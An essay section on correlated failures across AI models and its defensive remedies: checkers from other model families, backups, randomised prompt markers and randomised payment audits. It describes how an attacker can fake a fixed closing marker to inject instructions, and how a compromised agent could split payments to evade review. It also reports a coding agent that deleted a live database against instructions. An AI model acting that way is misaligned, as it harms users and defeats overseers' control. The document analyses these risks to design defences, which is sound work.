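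### Who controls the controller

A government that can stop every copy of a model can use that power for reasons other than safety. The letter Anthropic received on June 12 gave no details of the national security concern. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos for a set of US organisations, but Anthropic's international partners were still waiting four days later. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the talks with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A foreign customer could take that to mean the government wanted more than to close a security gap.

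Other governments noticed. Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026) covers the US Secretary of State's effort in July to counter talk of an American "kill switch". A day later, members of Congress announced a bill with that name.

Anthropic complied with the June order but objected to how the government had made it. The company believes that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Scores would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale would make it harder to shut down a model over a trivial jailbreak.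 But the companies drafting it also sell or host the models, so regulators would have reason to want a say in the scoring.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had more detailed limits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

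The 45-day limit would not have affected the June order, which lasted 18 days, but the required finding might have prevented it. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For the risk that a model would help someone develop a cyberweapon to count, the help had to be unavailable to the public elsewhere. If Anthropic was right that many other models could do the same thing, the government would have struggled to meet that test. However, these limits covered only orders based on catastrophic risk, so a future administration might still have used export controls for a different stated reason. The sponsor has since revised the bill.

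A company can misuse its control while attracting less publicity than a government order would. Suppose 100 million voters use the same chatbot, and a line in its system prompt shifts the vote of one user in 500. That would move 200,000 votes, though each user would see only a few slightly slanted answers. If those voters were spread across several competing models, the line would reach fewer of them, and outsiders could compare the models' answers.

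After the unauthorised change to Grok in May 2025, xAI began publishing the chatbot's system prompts. Readers can now spot a suspicious instruction, if the published prompt is the one xAI uses. A change to the weights is much harder to detect. Outsiders can put the same questions to a hosted model before and after an update, but they have to guess which questions will reveal the change, and the old version may soon be unavailable.

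## Adding diversity while keeping central correction

Dividing voters among several chatbots limits the effect of one slanted prompt, but then no single developer can correct all the answers. Some other kinds of diversity reduce a developer's control much less.

| Difference | Failures it can reduce | What happens to central correction |
|---|---|---|
| Second model family | Outages, bad updates and attacks specific to one model | Two developers, each with its own patches and logs |
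| Checker from another family | Mistakes that only the first model makes | An update to either model calls for a new joint test |
| Older version kept ready | Faults that arrived with the latest update | One developer controls both, but has to keep protecting the old one |
| Varied prompts or evidence | Slips, and mistakes that one wording or source causes | Each prompt fix needs testing in every variant |
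| Varied permissions and timing | The size of the harm, and simultaneous actions | The weights and their patches stay the same |
| Randomised details | Attacks that rely on a predictable detail | One patch still serves every copy |

### What stays the same when the vendor changes

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that the common practice of treating a separate team or supplier as independent is no longer safe when AI models write, defend and test software. A widely used standard for checking software sets technical, managerial and financial conditions for independence. Two companies can meet all three and still use the same model, or models fine-tuned from the same base.

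Ghanem lists six things that a writer and a checker can share, which are training data, weight ancestry, training procedure, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard applied. A checker from a different vendor usually differs in training procedure and some of its ancestry, but both vendors have probably trained on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same mistakes. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, there were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs sometimes failed, and in 87 of those pairs the failures overlapped completely.

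Ghanem therefore wants companies to measure independence. For a given task, let b be the chance that the writer introduces a flaw and t the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a flaw gets through is

average of (b × t) = (average b × average t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to be weak on the same tasks as the writer. This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument about difficult inputs, applied to a writer and a checker instead of two writers. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is the actual rate at which flaws get through, divided by the rate expected if the writer and checker failed independently.

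Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 100 of which have a flaw, and the checker misses 20% of flaws planted by someone else. If the checker were independent of the writer, about 20 flawed programs would get through. If 60 get through, the ratio is 3. A ratio below 1 would mean the checker is unusually good at catching this writer's mistakes.

The ratio can differ between kinds of flaw, and an update to either model can change it. A team that tests five kinds, using 100 of the writer's own flaws and 100 planted ones for each, needs 1,000 examples for every round of testing. The team also has to keep the examples secret and replace them regularly, or an attacker could prepare for them.

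*Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no new experiment. Its central claim is that models from one family will fail together across writing, defending and testing, but existing evidence covers only pairs of roles. Ghanem treats the claim as a hypothesis and says what would refute it, such as a ratio close to 1 for writers and checkers from the same family. A finding that the vendor's name predicts most of the differences in the ratio would count against the warning about vendors.

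### A second model family

A second model is most useful when the first has stopped working or an attacker has found a way into it, and less useful against ordinary mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A single program passed every test 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91% of the time. That improvement was 44% of what independent failures would have produced, and that share fell below 30% when all five programs came from one model.

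Mixing model families can improve accuracy more than running one model more often. In *X-Coder* (2026), a vote among four solutions from one model gave the right test output 89.9% of the time. Using two solutions from that model and two from another family raised this to 92.6%, which removed about a quarter of the errors without adding any runs. Doubling the mixed group to eight solutions added only 0.4 points. The second model may have been better at the task, which would explain part of the gain.

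The best choice of second model depends on whether it will vote alongside other models or serve as a backup. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) examined a method that learned how much weight to give each of 15 models. The method gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), while a model's own accuracy made almost no difference to its weight. That is a sensible way to choose a voter, but a backup has to do the whole job alone, so its accuracy matters much more. *RAL2M* (2026) also warns that adding weak models to a vote can make it worse, because they may outvote a strong model when they share the same mistake.

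Such gains are modest partly because the rival models are so similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

A customer using two model families needs two sets of prompts and tests, and must report any newly found flaw to two developers. An unused backup can also stop working without anyone noticing, for example because a tool has changed. Sending it a small share of real requests every day would reveal this.

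### Checkers that repeat the mistake

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six small open-weight models questions about medical images and then had them check the answers. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. The researchers also had every model check every other model's wrong answers without saying where they came from. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the checker's own. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 89% of its own.

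Even when a model answered the question again without seeing the original answer, it repeated the same error, or a compatible one, 79% of the time.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that models from other families were better at choosing among a model's answers than that model was, on all seven benchmarks. But adding another family did not help in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), where Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues built a procedure in which models quoted evidence for or against a claim and another model audited each quotation. Its verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time, and an auditor from another family made them neither more accurate nor more independent of a single model's judgment. One possible reason is that every model read the same evidence, so a misleading passage could affect them all. The jury also combined several models' opinions, while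 this procedure relied on one auditor.

A better test can help catch wrong answers even without a second model. Jin and colleagues had a model answer a question again without seeing its first answer, then turn the difference between the two answers into a small question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A fresh copy answered that question without seeing either answer, and the first answer was accepted only if the copy's observation supported it. Across the models, this lowered the rate of accepting wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that hid the original answer. An early version of the test caught 24% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the right ones.

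Ghanem prefers checkers that are not language models, where they exist. A program that detects memory errors doesn't share a model's tendencies, and the same version gives the same output each time, so it needs less retesting. But it can find only the kinds of error it was written to find, and it can't detect whether the instructions were wrong. Ghanem leaves that judgment to people, along with responsibility for the result and the power to stop the system.

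### An older version kept ready

Keeping an older version of the same model gives up less control, because one developer can see and change both versions. It helps when the latest update introduced the fault, as in the GPT-4o rollback, but not when both versions share the fault.

Direct measurements of how often successive versions of a model fail together are hard to find. The nearest evidence is *Hidden Clones* (2026), which compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. This suggests that a model from the same family is a somewhat worse backup than one from a different family. Successive versions of one model may be more alike than the same-family models in that study.

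Before switching to the old version, the developer should test it on examples of the new fault, which takes little time and shows whether it has the fault too. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, so the old version also needs continued protection. If nobody has defended it for a year, it may be an easier target than the version it replaces.

### Different wording and different data

Varying the prompt is easy but usually achieves little. Nogueira and colleagues tried three styles of prompt and five programming languages, and both mattered much less than the choice of model. Pavlíček and colleagues asked one model about each of 300 claims five times, with the evidence in a different order each time. The majority verdict was right on 196 claims, compared with 186 for a single reading. Like other repeated votes, this mainly removes slips, and it takes about five times as much computation.

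A developer could go further and train several models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how much this helps if there is only one training set. They imagine several firms that each use a model to accept or reject people, and study the chance that every model misclassifies the same person.

Cohen and colleagues trace such shared errors to two sources. One is the random numbers used in training, which may lead one run to get a case right and another to get it wrong, so retraining can help. The other is training data that lack what a model needs to get the case right, and then most runs will fail whatever the random numbers are. This resembles the difference between slips and misconceptions, but it concerns repeated training instead of repeated answers.

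Their proof that extra data can be unavoidable uses a rare group. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, every model trained on it lacks the evidence to recognise the condition, however many models there are. Cutting that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records in total, and each further tenfold cut takes about 2,300 more. In general, reducing the chance of a shared error to γ can require an amount of data proportional to log(1/γ).

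They also prove a more hopeful result for replicable training methods. If the random numbers stay fixed, such a method will usually make the same prediction about a person even when it learns from a fresh sample. Let q be the chance that one run misjudges the person, which must be below one half, and ρ the chance that a fresh sample changes the prediction. With probability at least 1 − √ρ, the training data are good enough that k runs on them all fail with a probability of at most

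(2q + √ρ)^k

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least nine samples in ten, all three runs would fail at most 0.8% of the time. But replicable methods need much more data than ordinary ones. For a handful of models, Cohen and colleagues find it more efficient to train each on its own sample.

Splitting a fixed amount of data has a different drawback: each model learns from less. In one setting, two models trained on separate halves can be less likely to both fail than a single model trained on all the data is to fail. This helps someone who can apply for a loan at two banks. But a patient whose hospital uses only one of the two models might have been better off with the model trained on all the data.

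A shared base model can also increase joint failures. Suppose products built on half of all possible base models get a certain case wrong 20% of the time, and products built on the other half never do. Two products will both fail on that case 1% of the time if their bases are chosen separately, but 2% of the time if they share a base.

The proofs concern yes-or-no decisions and randomly sampled data. Language model developers gather much of their text from the same web, so a second developer may not have a separate sample. It may be easier to add new information when the model is used. A hospital could give its checker a laboratory result that the first model did not have, though it would then have to keep both sources accurate.

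### Different limits and different timing

Copies that make the same mistake do less harm if most of them can't act on it. If a hospital lets only one copy in ten change patient records, a fault shared by all the copies can alter records only through that tenth. Ghanem recommends letting models act alone mainly where their actions are limited in scope and people can quickly undo them. Ghanem also describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to make changes. The agent's developer then separated development data from live data, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction again.

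Timing matters most when copies affect one another. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage investments for individual clients. Each agent estimates which shares will do well and adjusts the client's portfolio. Many also sell automatically when prices swing too much or when the client has lost more than 15%. The simulation uses the real returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades move prices further.

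Kohli measured how far the agents' trading pushed down the whole market over the worst five-day periods, the most extreme 1%.

| Change to the agents | Change in extreme market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | +0.2%, with a margin of error of 5 points |
| Strong random noise in each agent's estimates | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
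| A cap on the agents' total trading when it surges | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

When an agent prefers one share to another, it sells one to buy the other, which hardly moves the market as a whole. A risk rule makes it sell everything at once. Using ten providers would vary the agents' opinions about individual shares, but the same risk rules would still make them sell on the same day. Adding noise made things worse because the agents traded on it, turning over their portfolios about ten times as fast.

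The best remedy also depended on the selling rule. When every agent sold in response to price swings, varying the settings reduced the extreme falls by 65%, while slower trading reduced them by only 19%. When every agent sold in response to losses, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

Having more providers helped when an attack or error affected only one of them. Kohli gave one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, by 0.67% when it served 40%, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, regardless of the number of providers.

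The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the simulation represents other investors only through their effect on prices. Real investors might buy when the agents sell, or sell before them, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The mechanism doesn't depend on them.

Varying the settings preserves central correction well, because the company can still change the rule for every client with one update. But the company has to test the whole range of settings, and it may have to explain to clients why a market fall triggered a sale for one but not another.

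### Details an attacker cannot predict

Like Birman and Schneider's automated diversity, Kohli's risk settings vary only details that don't affect the purpose. A client needs some limit on losses, but the limit doesn't have to be exactly 15%. The noise in the agents' estimates did affect the purpose, because the agents acted on those estimates.

Developers can also vary details of the harness around a model. Many products mark the beginning and end of a web page or document to show the model which text comes from outside. If the closing marker is always the same, an attacker can include it in a page and make the text after it look like the operator's own instructions. If each document gets a new marker of eight random hexadecimal digits, the attacker has about a one in four billion chance of guessing it. Random markers don't stop an injection that persuades the model to follow it without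 faking a marker.

Operators can also randomise their checks. If a bank reviews only payments above $10,000, a compromised agent can avoid review by making many smaller ones. If the bank also reviews a random 5% of all payments, the chance that 100 fraudulent payments all escape review is only 0.6%. The software that chooses which payments to review should run where the agent can't read or change it.

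Randomising details adds little patching work, because the developer still maintains one version. But it makes faults harder to reproduce, so the software should record the random values it uses each time.

### One hospital, three designs

Suppose a hospital wants AI to draft medication lists for 1,000 patients a day as they go home. It can use model A alone, divide the patients between A and another company's model B, or have B check every draft from A. Assume the following:

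- Each model makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of its drafts.
- B misses 30% of planted mistakes but 50% of A's, which is a coincident-failure ratio of about 1.7.
- Each model is unavailable on 1% of days, and the correlation between their outages is 0.1.
- If the models share the patients, either can take over all of them. If B is the checker, the hospital uses no draft that B hasn't checked.
- Each model has a 1% chance a year of leaking the records it handles, again with a correlation of 0.1.

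Both models are then unavailable on 0.11% of days (0.01² + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99), and at least one is unavailable on 1.89%. The same calculation applies to leaks.

| Harm | A alone | A and B share the patients | A drafts, B checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes that get through each day | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Days a year without drafts | 3.7 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Chance of any leak in a year | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

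The checker is best for preventing mistakes, sharing the patients is best for keeping the service running, and using one model is best for avoiding any leak. Compared with sharing, the checker prevents about 3,650 mistakes a year but adds 6.5 days without drafts, so the checker is better if a day without drafts does less harm than about 560 mistakes. A hospital would probably choose the checker, because pharmacists can write the lists by hand for a day. A bank that uses AI to process urgent payments might prefer to share the work.

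Using Model A alone is better than splitting the patients between two models only if a leak would do more harm than a year without drafts. Even then, a leak from one of the two models would expose only about half of the records. A checker sees every draft, so a leak from it would not be limited in this way.

How much B helps as a checker depends heavily on how different it is from A. If B missed 90% of A's mistakes, it would stop only two a day, and the hospital should accept the extra outages only if a day without drafts did less harm than about 112 mistakes. If A checked its own drafts and missed 71% of its mistakes, as the models tested by Jin and colleagues did, about 14 a day would get through, and the hospital would need no second supplier and face no added risk of a leak. A simple program that compares each dose with a table of safe limits would catch fewer kinds of mistake, but it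 could run on the hospital's own computers.

The hospital can also change the rule that makes the checker fragile. B could normally check A's drafts, and if either model is unavailable, the other could write the drafts while pharmacists read every list. The hospital would then have about ten mistakes on a normal day and only 0.4 days a year without drafts, but it would have to test B at both writing and checking drafts.

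These rankings are only as reliable as their assumptions, and the error rates and the correlation need separate estimates. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models joint errors in a way that lets a user change either the error rates or the correlation while holding the other fixed. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation to gradually wider use, and comparing several kinds of evidence. The hospital could start with old cases, then have the models write drafts that nobody uses, and measure how often B misses A's real mistakes before relying on B.

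*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates the capital a bank would need to cover its AI agents' losses in a very bad year. A single agent requires $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each requires only $153 because their losses rarely coincide. If all 256 share a base model, each requires $782, which adds about $161,000 across the fleet. No bank could find 256 independent models, and adding a second base model would save only part of that sum, so at these figures the capital saved might not pay for the extra testing.
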